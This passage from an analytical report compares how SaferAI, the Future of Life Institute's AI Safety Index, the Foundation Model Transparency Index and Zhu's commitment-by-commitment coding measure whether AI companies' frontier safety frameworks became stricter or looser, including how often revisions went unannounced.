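| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Vaguer monitoring and optional safety case updates | Monitoring whether safeguards still work |
| | Less precise capability thresholds | Definition of thresholds; risk tolerance |
| | Allowance for competitors' models | Risk tolerance |
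| | Named councils removed | Advice and challenge to management |

The study lists only losses and doesn't give their size. Both companies also strengthened some commitments and added others. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only developer to address all four kinds of danger they looked for.

Earlier totals give a rough idea of the revisions' overall effect. SaferAI published scores for five companies in mid-2025, before either revision: 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. In the later study, xAI scored two points lower and Google DeepMind's score was unchanged. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point although neither had issued a new version in between, so a one-point difference probably reflects the scoring rather than the text, and xAI's two-point drop is only slightly larger.

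Google DeepMind's total score did not reflect a revision in which Zhu counts 17 weakened or removed commitments. Either improvements offset the losses, or the losses were too small to show after rounding. The scores for single criteria are much more useful for measuring change. SaferAI keeps its method fixed and publishes its reasons, so anyone who disagrees about a particular clause can change the relevant score and recalculate the total.

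SaferAI has changed its method since its first ratings, published in October 2024, which gave six companies marks out of five. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, in *Time* magazine, reports that Anthropic led and xAI got zero. For that round, SaferAI considered everything a company had published, including research papers and reports on particular models. It now counts only the framework, because a research paper may describe something a company did once and has no plan to repeat. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but this does not show that their frameworks had become looser, because the two rounds used such different evidence.

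The study also predates the revisions of 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy got 100% for the frequency of its evaluations because it required new ones after both a set time interval and a set increase in computing power. Version 3.4 has no compute trigger, so it would presumably score lower, though Anthropic might regain some of the lost points for its new Risk Reports. Naver got 90% on the same criterion for a testing schedule that it has since dropped. SaferAI's online ratings, which it updated in July 2026, are the best place to look for scores of the later versions.

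### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card on AI companies that covers much more than their frameworks. The first edition, in 2024, had seven reviewers and covered six companies, according to the institute's list of past editions. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies with 33 indicators, the December 2025 edition covered eight with 35, and the summer 2026 edition covers nine with 37.

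The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator, partly through a survey of the companies, and sort it into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Outside reviewers then give each company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. They decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall grade.

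The seven reviewers in summer 2026 were David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Six are academics, and Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Trager was new to the panel.

| Company | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Frameworks, summer 2025 | Frameworks, summer 2026 |
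|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | D+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) | Not graded | D- |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
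| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

The overall grade is poor evidence about frameworks, because frameworks account for only a sixth of it. The rest depends on factors such as safety benchmarks, watermarks and protection for whistleblowers. In 2026 the institute added indicators for military use and for how companies respond to serious incidents, so even the "current harms" domain does not cover quite the same topics as before.

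xAI's overall score fell by 0.58 between the two summers, from a D to an F. Its framework grade fell only from D+ to D. A D+ is an average of at least 1.3 but less than 1.7, and a D is at least 1.0, so the framework average fell by less than 0.7. Divided by six, that explains less than 0.12 of the overall fall. Larger drops came in governance, from C- to F, and in information sharing, from C+ to D. The company also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators for information sharing.

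Letter grades can also make a tiny change look important. OpenAI went from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its summer score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the boundary. The institute's text gives it a C+ in one place, while the tables give it a C. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year, although it published no framework in that time.

### The grades for safety frameworks

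The domain for safety frameworks is the part of the index that bears on stringency. Its four indicators correspond to SaferAI's four dimensions. The institute's reviewers did the grading themselves, but SaferAI supplied some of the evidence, so agreement between the two about a company counts for less than it would if they had gathered their evidence separately.

Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, the framework grades for Anthropic and Google DeepMind rose by two steps each, and those for OpenAI and Meta rose by one. xAI was the only company whose grade fell.

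OpenAI's rise shows why higher grades are weak evidence that frameworks have changed. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework was in force at both assessments, so a new version can't explain the better grade. The reviewers may have credited other documents or judged the same text more leniently.

A new reviewer could have the same effect. If three reviewers each give a framework a C, worth 2.0, and a fourth joins and gives it a B+, worth 3.3, the average rises to 2.33, which is a C+. The grade goes up even though neither the framework nor the original reviewers' opinions have changed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. It could largely solve the problem by also publishing the average for only the reviewers who took part in both editions.

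The lower grades are also hard to interpret as measures of a framework's text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but each got a D-, partly for signing safety commitments and partly for having dedicated safety teams. xAI has published five versions of its framework and got a D, only one step higher. The reviewers complained that its text names no decision-making authority and no audit or oversight body, which in their view leaves its thresholds "effectively non-binding". That criticism is fair, but a reader can't tell from a D or a D- whether a company has a framework.

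### The finding on pause commitments

The most widely reported finding of the institute's summer 2026 edition was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making them depend on competitors. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

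The finding rests on the reviewers' written comments. One thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The objection to OpenAI was that it can adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The Future of Life Institute also reports a comment that Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta has backslid on its own commitments.

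The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which replaced a nearly unconditional promise with two narrow ones. OpenAI added a relative-risk clause but made its rule for the Critical level stricter on paper. "Voided" seems too strong for Google DeepMind, whose framework still requires adequate security before the company develops a dangerous model further, although the company can relax that standard to match its rivals. Meta's old ban on releasing high-risk models may never have been absolute. All four companies changed their texts in ways that could make it easier to continue, but only Anthropic clearly gave up a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

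Russell's summary goes further than these texts support. He says on the Future of Life Institute's page for the index that companies have backed away from commitments to release systems only with safety measures suited to the systems' capabilities, and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Most of the leading frameworks still require adequate safeguards before a dangerous model is released. The main change is in how much companies can take their competitors into account when deciding what is adequate.

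OpenAI published its clause in April 2025, before the institute's summer 2025 edition, while Anthropic and Meta made their changes in 2026. The finding therefore describes what had happened by June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, not a retreat by all four companies since the previous edition.

The reviewers raised the framework grades of the same four companies, but a pause commitment is a small part of what they were grading. Several of the companies had also published longer documents with more detail on threats, safeguards and responsibilities. The reviewers praised Anthropic for its definitions, risk tiers and external reviews, and Meta for its threat modelling. A framework can improve in all these respects while its pause commitment gets weaker. Readers who mainly want to know about that commitment can ignore the grade and rely on the reviewers' comments, which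 they can compare with the texts.

The comments are worth checking partly because the institute has strong views about what companies should do. For example, one of its information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. This indicator does not directly affect the framework grades, but a reader who rejects that call would choose different indicators.

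### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

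Part of that fall may come from changes in the test. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies kept an average of 58 and three newcomers averaged 20, the overall average would drop to about 49 without any company disclosing less. Comparing only the companies in both editions, on the indicators that stayed the same, would separate changes in the test from changes in disclosure.

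Even a clean comparison would be weak evidence of whether frameworks had become stricter. IBM had the highest score in 2025, at 95, yet according to METR it has no framework for severe risks. A company can describe its training data in full and promise nothing about what it will do if its model proves dangerous. It can also loosen its framework while promising to disclose more. OpenAI did this when it promised to publish more of its test results in the same revision that dropped its pass mark for safeguarded models.

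The index is more useful for checking whether companies keep the disclosure promises in their frameworks. xAI scored 14 in 2025, tied for last with the image company Midjourney. Yet SaferAI gave xAI's framework 75% for its commitments to tell the public about risks, and none of the twelve frameworks scored higher. The two measures cover different information, so the gap does not prove that xAI broke a commitment. But Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

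## Comparing versions commitment by commitment

Finding the changes that a total score can hide requires listing each commitment in the old version and looking for it in the new one. Zhu did this in *Silent Revision*, a preprint from September 2026, for the seven developers that have issued a second version. Zhu also checked whether readers could learn what had changed from only the company's own account of a revision, such as its changelog.

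### The versions that Zhu compared

Zhu gathered 43 framework files from the twelve developers: 31 labelled versions, nine files that a company replaced without changing the version label, and three Korean texts from Naver. The corpus also has nine companion documents, because a commitment that disappears from a framework may have moved to one of them. Each file that Zhu could retrieve has a published hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so other researchers can confirm they are reading the same text.

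The 31 versions form 19 consecutive pairs, and Zhu's main results come from 12 of them. For five of the other seven, Anthropic published a marked-up text showing every edit. The remaining two are the revisions that produced Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0, and the paper doesn't explain why it leaves them out. Omitting Google DeepMind's revision probably matters more, because it added deceptive alignment to the company's framework.

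The twelve pairs contain 710 "commitment instances". Zhu counts a commitment again in every revision it passes through, so the number of distinct commitments is smaller. For example, xAI's four revisions contribute 175 instances of older commitments, although none of the four older texts had more than 48 commitments.

### From a sentence to a code

A sentence counts as a commitment if the company, or someone with a named role in it, takes on a practice, in wording anywhere from "must" to "may". Definitions, descriptions of the dangers and reports of past tests do not count. For each commitment, Zhu looks for the passage in the new version that covers the same subject, even if it has moved to another section, and assigns one of six codes. Alder's promise to publish its trial results within thirty days can illustrate them.

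| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | No material change | Alder rewords the promise and moves it to another section |
| Strengthened | At least one element becomes stricter and none looser | Alder will publish within ten days |
| Weakened | At least one element becomes looser | Alder "aims to" publish within thirty days |
| Removed | Nothing in the new version takes its place | The promise disappears |
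| Relocated | It survives only in a companion document or in non-binding recommendations | Alder moves the promise to a legal compliance document |
| Added | The old version had no counterpart | Alder also promises to publish its methods |

If a framework promises tests for dangers "including" cyberattacks and biological weapons, Zhu treats the list as part of the promise, so dropping an item is a material change. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "for example" does not count as one. The rule is sensible, but some companies may not have chosen between the two phrases so carefully.

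Naver's replaced testing schedule shows how much judgement the coding takes. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) included quarterly tests, and an extra test after a sixfold gain in performance, to notice early if people might lose control of a system. Naver wrote that the computing power used in training could serve as an indicator of performance, so if it had trained a successor with seven times as much computing power in February, it would not have waited until the end of March to test it.

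This schedule was marked as removed in the first round of coding because no counterpart was found in Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). Zhu later changed the code to weakened, treating the new framework's assessments before and after launch as the counterpart. The change doesn't affect Zhu's main results, which count removals and weakenings together. The new code may be generous to Naver, though, because the new framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the old schedule addressed.

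The last step is to read the company's account of the revision. Naver said in its press release that it was replacing "a single performance-based criterion" with separate criteria for context, use case and impact, so Zhu coded the change as announced, which is debatable. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported the same announcement as a refinement of the evaluation criteria. Someone who read only the announcement would know that Naver now considers more than performance, but probably not that it had dropped the quarterly tests.

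### The direction of change

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies also added 173 new ones.

| Revision | Commitments in the older version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
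| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

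Weakenings outnumber strengthenings in nine of the twelve pairs. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and xAI's revision of December 2025. One of the nine, xAI's second draft, has only one change, so it adds little evidence.

The 75% is a share of the changes, not of all commitments. The older versions contained 536 commitments. Across all revisions, companies weakened or dropped about 43% of these, left 43% (about 230) unchanged and strengthened 14%. Individual revisions varied widely. OpenAI weakened or dropped 30 of its 41 commitments, while Microsoft weakened or dropped only 9 of its 40.

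Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings. The share falls to 67% without Anthropic, and is between 73% and 78% if any other single company is left out. If each of the twelve pairs counts equally, regardless of how many changes it contains, the average is 69%.

The result also depends on Zhu's rule that mixed changes count as weakened. There are 54 mixed changes, including Meta's new rule for high-risk models. The share of weakenings is 70% if mixed changes are excluded and about 58% if they are all counted as strengthened. Weakenings are the majority in all three cases.

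These figures also give every change the same weight. Anthropic's retreat from pausing unilaterally counts the same as Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework once a year instead of twice. A few codes are also debatable. Zhu counts Anthropic's 2024 provision for interim safeguards as a weakening, although those safeguards had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard. The 75% figure excludes new commitments, so it can't show whether they made up for the losses.

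### The silent revision rate

Zhu next compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. A change is announced if the account makes clear that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its group. Only the company's own publications count, so an employee's explanation on a personal blog would not make a change announced.

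The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Additions count as material changes here, so a company that adds a promise without mentioning it also raises its rate. xAI has no rate because it has never published an account of a revision. The other six companies made 392 material changes in eight revisions.

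Microsoft has the highest rate. Zhu found 21 material changes in its revision of February 2026 and coded 3 as announced, 5 as partly announced and 13 as silent:

strict rate = (13 + 5) / 21 = 18/21 = 86%

lenient rate = 13/21 = 62%

One of the six items in the change log of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu matches this item to the move to yearly discussions of the framework, and codes the change as partly announced because "adjusting" could mean more or less often. If Microsoft had written "reducing", its strict rate would have been 17/21 (81%) and its lenient rate would have stayed the same.

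Another item in the log is an adjustment to how often Microsoft repeats its deeper capability assessments. In the 2025 version, Microsoft promised to repeat them at least every six months. It now promises to repeat them if a deployed model's risk changes materially, for instance because customers have become able to fine-tune it. Someone who read only the log would know that the timing had changed, but not that Microsoft had dropped the fixed schedule.

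Some edits have no entry of their own. The log ends with an item about other edits "for clarity and transparency", but that is too general to count under Zhu's rules. In the 2025 version, the results of capability tests and an assessment of outside risk factors "then inform" the decision on a model's risk level, while in the 2026 version they "may also inform" it. Other unlisted edits are improvements. Microsoft now promises to publish every material revision within 30 days of adopting it, whereas before it promised only to publish updates at once "where appropriate". (The paper prints Zhu's code for just one of Microsoft's changes. The rest are in the coding sheet released with it.)

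Across all eight revisions, companies announced 140 changes, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate is therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%. The gap is large because companies often mentioned only a general subject, such as security requirements, without saying what had happened to each commitment.

Both rates depend on how finely an assessor divides the text. Suppose Alder changes three commitments in its section on trials and one in its section on governance, and its changelog mentions only the governance change. The rate is 75% by commitment but 50% by section. When Zhu grouped the 392 changes into 170 sections, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. This grouping is generous to companies because a section counts as announced if the company announced any change in it. When Zhu instead counted a section as silent if more than half of its changes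 were unannounced, the strict rate was 58%.

Companies were least informative about governance, where the strict rate was 78%, and most informative about which dangers they test for, where the rate was 46%. Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences between subjects, and many of the groups are small. Still, comparing the governance sections directly is a good use of limited time, because changes there are easy to miss and can affect who can stop a release.

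### Marked-up texts, changelogs and announcements

Companies explain their revisions in marked-up texts that show every deletion and insertion, changelogs that list individual changes, or announcements in ordinary prose. The table covers the eight traced revisions that came with a changelog or an announcement. "Items" are the separate entries or labelled points that Zhu counted in each of these.

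| Revision | Form | Items | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | Changelog | 11 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Announcement | 3 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI 2 | Changelog | 12 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Announcement | 3 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Changelog | 6 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
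| Meta 2 | Changelog | 7 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2026 | Changelog | 6 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2.0 | Announcement | 3 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Changelogs did somewhat better than announcements, with a strict rate of 61% compared with 70% for announcements. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because 13% of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions as announcements would produce a gap at least as large.

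Zhu puts more weight on the number of items. Across the eight revisions, the number of items has a rank correlation of -0.58 with the strict rate, compared with -0.24 for the length of the account in words, so companies that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unexplained. This evidence is also weak, because with eight cases a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before statisticians would normally rule out chance, and the figure drops to -0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each published six items with their latest revisions, yet those revisions have the highest and lowest strict rates in the table. It seems to matter more whether an item names a particular commitment and gives the direction of the change.

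Only Anthropic publishes marked-up texts, and it did so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu assigns those five revisions a silent-change rate of zero because the marked-up texts show every edit. To test this, Zhu traced one of the five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The marked-up text showed all five changes. If Anthropic had published only its changelog and version page, two of the changes would have counted as silent on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

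The zero is a little too low, however, because nothing Anthropic published states the direction of two of those five changes, and readers had to work it out from the edited sentences. Zhu would code such a change in a changelog as only partly announced, and by that standard the strict rate for this revision would be 40%. A marked-up text ensures that the company can't leave anything out, but it is less helpful for a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, where almost every line would be marked. Ideally, companies would publish both a marked-up text and a list of the changes that matter, and Zhu argues that the law should require such a list.

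A changelog is also less useful when readers can't check it against the older versions. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the first three were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu collected the corpus.

### Whether companies are quieter about weakenings

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, which is no clear difference.

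| | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Partly announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |

Companies were about as likely to omit a weakening as a strengthening. But when they did mention a weakening, they were more likely to describe it vaguely, as Microsoft did with "adjusting".

Zhu calculates that a gap as large as the strict one would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation treats all the changes as independent, but the changes in a given revision were all described by the same company's staff. Zhu does not rely on the same test when comparing changelogs with announcements for this reason. Looking at each revision separately is safer. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, and a result that lopsided in either direction would arise by chance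 about 7% of the time. Several of those seven comparisons involve only two to four strengthenings.

The pattern comes largely from Google DeepMind. In its two traced revisions, it fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. Its version 3.1 has the lowest strict rate of all, mainly because the company described its improvements well. Without Google DeepMind, the counts in Zhu's appendix give a strict rate of 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The evidence that companies announce weakenings less fully than strengthenings is therefore much stronger for Google DeepMind than for AI companies in general.

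Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued in her work on the *Challenger* disaster that specialists in a large organisation see only their own part and nobody sees the whole. The people who write a changelog may therefore notice only the changes they meant to make. This would explain why changelogs omit so much, but not why they would omit weakenings more often. The second explanation is that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do, and so describe additions more readily than weakenings. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits the results better.

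Neither explanation requires anyone to hide anything, and Zhu does not infer intent. Staff who spent months building a new safeguard will want to write about it, but nobody has the same reason to write about a deleted clause. A silent change is also public in one sense, because the company has published the new text. The rate measures how much a reader would miss by relying on the summary, not whether the omissions were deliberate.

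### How reliable the codes are

Zhu is the only person who judged the codes. One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 rows, and Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually. The same model then repeated the coding three times. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat differed from the existing codes, and fresh copies of the model recoded those rows without access to the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows.

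These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, largely because they moved more than 80 changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. The 30% therefore warrants more caution than the other two figures.

Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between coders, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the choice between announced, partly announced and silent, the two other models' answers differed from Zhu's in about 24% of the sampled cases where that choice arose. Chance would have produced roughly 60% disagreement, so alpha is about 1 - 0.24/0.60 = 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Alpha was above 0.9 both for whether a change was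 material and for which of the six outcomes applied.

Most disagreements were over the line between announced and partly announced, as in the Naver example. On the rows where this choice arose, the two models' codes would give strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's. The models' codes also included slightly fewer weakenings. A different coder would therefore probably lower the headline figures by a few points without reversing them.

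Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people. All the models applied rules that Zhu wrote, and they may make the same mistakes because they all come from Anthropic. Anthropic's own framework accounts for 165 of the 480 material changes. The results don't look favourable to the company, since 93% of the changes to existing commitments in its version 3.0 count as weakenings, but independent human coders would be a better check. Zhu has released the materials they would need.

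The data are also limited. Naver's total probably includes too many additions, because Zhu compared the new framework with an English summary page of the old one. Naver also has a longer English PDF, which might help to correct this. The PDF is dated 2024 but lists as its manager a safety centre that Naver set up in March 2026, so at least part of it must have been written later. We also can't tell whether 64% is unusually high until someone calculates the same rate for other kinds of policy, such as banks' risk policies.

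Zhu's tables also give two different counts, 24 and 23, for changes to existing commitments in Google DeepMind's version 3.0, so the overall total is either 307 or 306. The most likely cause is that Zhu coded one row as strengthened without counting it among the older commitments. That would also explain why the 536 older commitments and 173 additions add up to 709 instead of 710. The share of weakenings rounds to 75% either way.

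### The Midas Project's Watchtower

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, follows many of the same documents but doesn't try to calculate a rate. Its AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents some of the project's findings, the Watchtower also tracks violations. It therefore covers more than Zhu's study, which deals only with what companies write.

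The Watchtower can explain why a particular change matters, which is hard to do in a coding sheet. For example, Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law, and Gallagher argues that the company now has two sets of rules, with detailed commitments in a voluntary policy and vaguer ones in a legally binding document. Zhu's codes capture only a small part of this, by marking a handful of commitments as relocated.

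But a log of notable cases can't show what is typical, because it doesn't count the promises that stayed the same or became stricter. Gallagher concludes that a system in which companies write their own rules "will converge on the weakest rules", but Zhu's fuller count is more mixed. Companies weakened commitments far more often than they strengthened them, though the reverse was true of the latest revisions by Meta and Google DeepMind, and several frameworks gained new duties. The Watchtower is most useful for finding notable changes, which readers can then check against the texts in Zhu's corpus.

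## Why the measures disagree and what a consistent scale requires

Whether the frameworks have become stricter depends partly on how an assessor treats new commitments. In Zhu's comparison of successive versions, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 commitments, strengthened 77 and added 173. Leaving out the additions gives the published figure of 75% weakening. If each addition instead counts as a tightening, the share falls to 230 out of 480, or 48%, and slightly more than half of all changes made the frameworks stricter. Meta's 2026 revision supplies a third of the additions. Without Meta, the share is 219 out of 399, or 55%. (The 48% and 55% are arithmetic on Zhu's counts, not results that Zhu reports.)

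### Counting new commitments

The table below applies both rules to each company. The first three columns of numbers add up Zhu's counts across the company's revisions, and the other three are calculated from them. The last column shows how much a new commitment must count, relative to a change in an existing one, for gains and losses to balance. For example, Google DeepMind's losses exceed its strengthenings by 6, and its 19 additions make up the difference if each counts as 6/19, or 0.32.

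| Developer | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Share weakened, without additions | Share weakened, with additions | Break-even value of an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | 88% | 62% | 1.85 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% | 2.80 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 | 58% | 39% | 0.32 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% | Already positive |
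| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% | 0.63 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 46% | 0.78 |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | 65% | 49% | 0.91 |
| All seven | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75% | 48% | 0.88 |

Six of the seven companies loosened their frameworks more than they tightened them if we count only changes to existing commitments, but only Anthropic and OpenAI did if we also count new commitments. The result for Google DeepMind changes even if a new commitment counts only a third as much as a change to an existing one, while the result for xAI changes only if the two count nearly the same.

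Each rule has a bias. Leaving out additions makes loosening look more common, because a company that takes on a new duty will often write a new sentence instead of editing an old one. Many old commitments also say "will", the top of Zhu's scale of obligation, so their wording can only get weaker. Counting additions in full makes tightening look more common, because a company can spread one duty over several sentences. For example, a promise to publish a report on five subjects might count as one addition or five.

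Counting the commitments in force gives another answer. Google DeepMind's framework grew from 33 commitments in version 2.0 to 39 in version 3.0, an increase of 18%, although the revision weakened or removed 17. Frameworks also look stricter when judged only by the dangers they cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication in 2025.

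Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, uses the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if different people using it get the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Kasirzadeh uses the distinction to criticise version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy as a measure of catastrophic risk, but it applies equally to measures of the frameworks themselves. Zhu's codes for the direction of change look reliable, since other coders (all AI models) mostly reproduced them. But agreement between coders can't show that a count of clauses is a valid measure of how much a framework requires.

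### Weighting commitments by importance

Meta's revision weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. One of the 11 is the rule for high-risk models, which changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Suppose that this rule has weight *w*, each new commitment has weight *a*, and every other change counts as 1. The revision is then a loosening overall if

10 + *w* > 13 + 57*a*, or *w* > 3 + 57*a*.

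If new commitments count for nothing, Meta's framework became looser as long as the rule on release matters more than three ordinary commitments, which many readers would accept. If a new commitment counts for a fifth of an ordinary change, the rule has to matter more than about 14 ordinary commitments for the framework to have become looser. If new commitments count in full, the rule has to matter more than 60. Someone who thinks a framework's main purpose is to stop dangerous releases might accept 14 but would probably hesitate at 60.

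A plain count of commitments still involves a choice of weights, because it gives every commitment the same weight. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. It also dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Each counts as one removal in Zhu's data, although the first could have required the company to delete a finished model and the second only required staff to keep a document up to date.

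Alaga and colleagues left their criteria unweighted. They also advised against a single overall grade, partly because they thought a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even with an A for everything else. They expected readers to average the grades anyway, so in a footnote they suggested a formula that multiplies the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight.

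Multiplying the scores penalises a very low score more than averaging does. A framework that scores 10%, 90% and 90% has a higher average than one that scores 50% three times (63% against 50%), but a lower product (8.1% against 12.5%). The weights in the suggested formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's result by the same number. To give effectiveness more weight, an assessor would have to raise its score to a power.

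Ideally, each commitment would be weighted by how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody has good enough estimates. Any weights would therefore be judgements, and someone other than the companies should defend them, since each company could favour the clauses it has kept. Kasirzadeh raises a similar question about Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and proposes international working groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers to justify such numbers. Such a group could also propose weights for commitments. Its members would probably disagree, so publishing the range of weights for which each verdict holds would be more useful than publishing one official set.

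### Different objects of measurement

Assessors disagree partly because they measure different things. SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also puts Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI attributes the difference to assessing only the commitments in the frameworks, where Meta is more explicit about how harm could occur and how it will monitor models after release. The other two also consider safety research and reports on individual models, so all three rankings could be right.

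A company can also score high after weakening or dropping many of its commitments. Anthropic weakened or dropped 47 of its 73 commitments in 2024 and still had the highest score in SaferAI's later assessment. It had more to lose because it had started with far more commitments than most companies. Naver's first framework, for example, had only 17, at least in the English summary that Zhu used.

### Precise losses and vague gains

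Counting rules gives equal weight to losing a precise rule and gaining a vague one. It can also be unclear how many rules a company has lost. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two cyberattack thresholds with numerical benchmarks, and version 3.0 has one shared definition. An assessor could record this as one weakened commitment, as two, or as one weakened and one removed.

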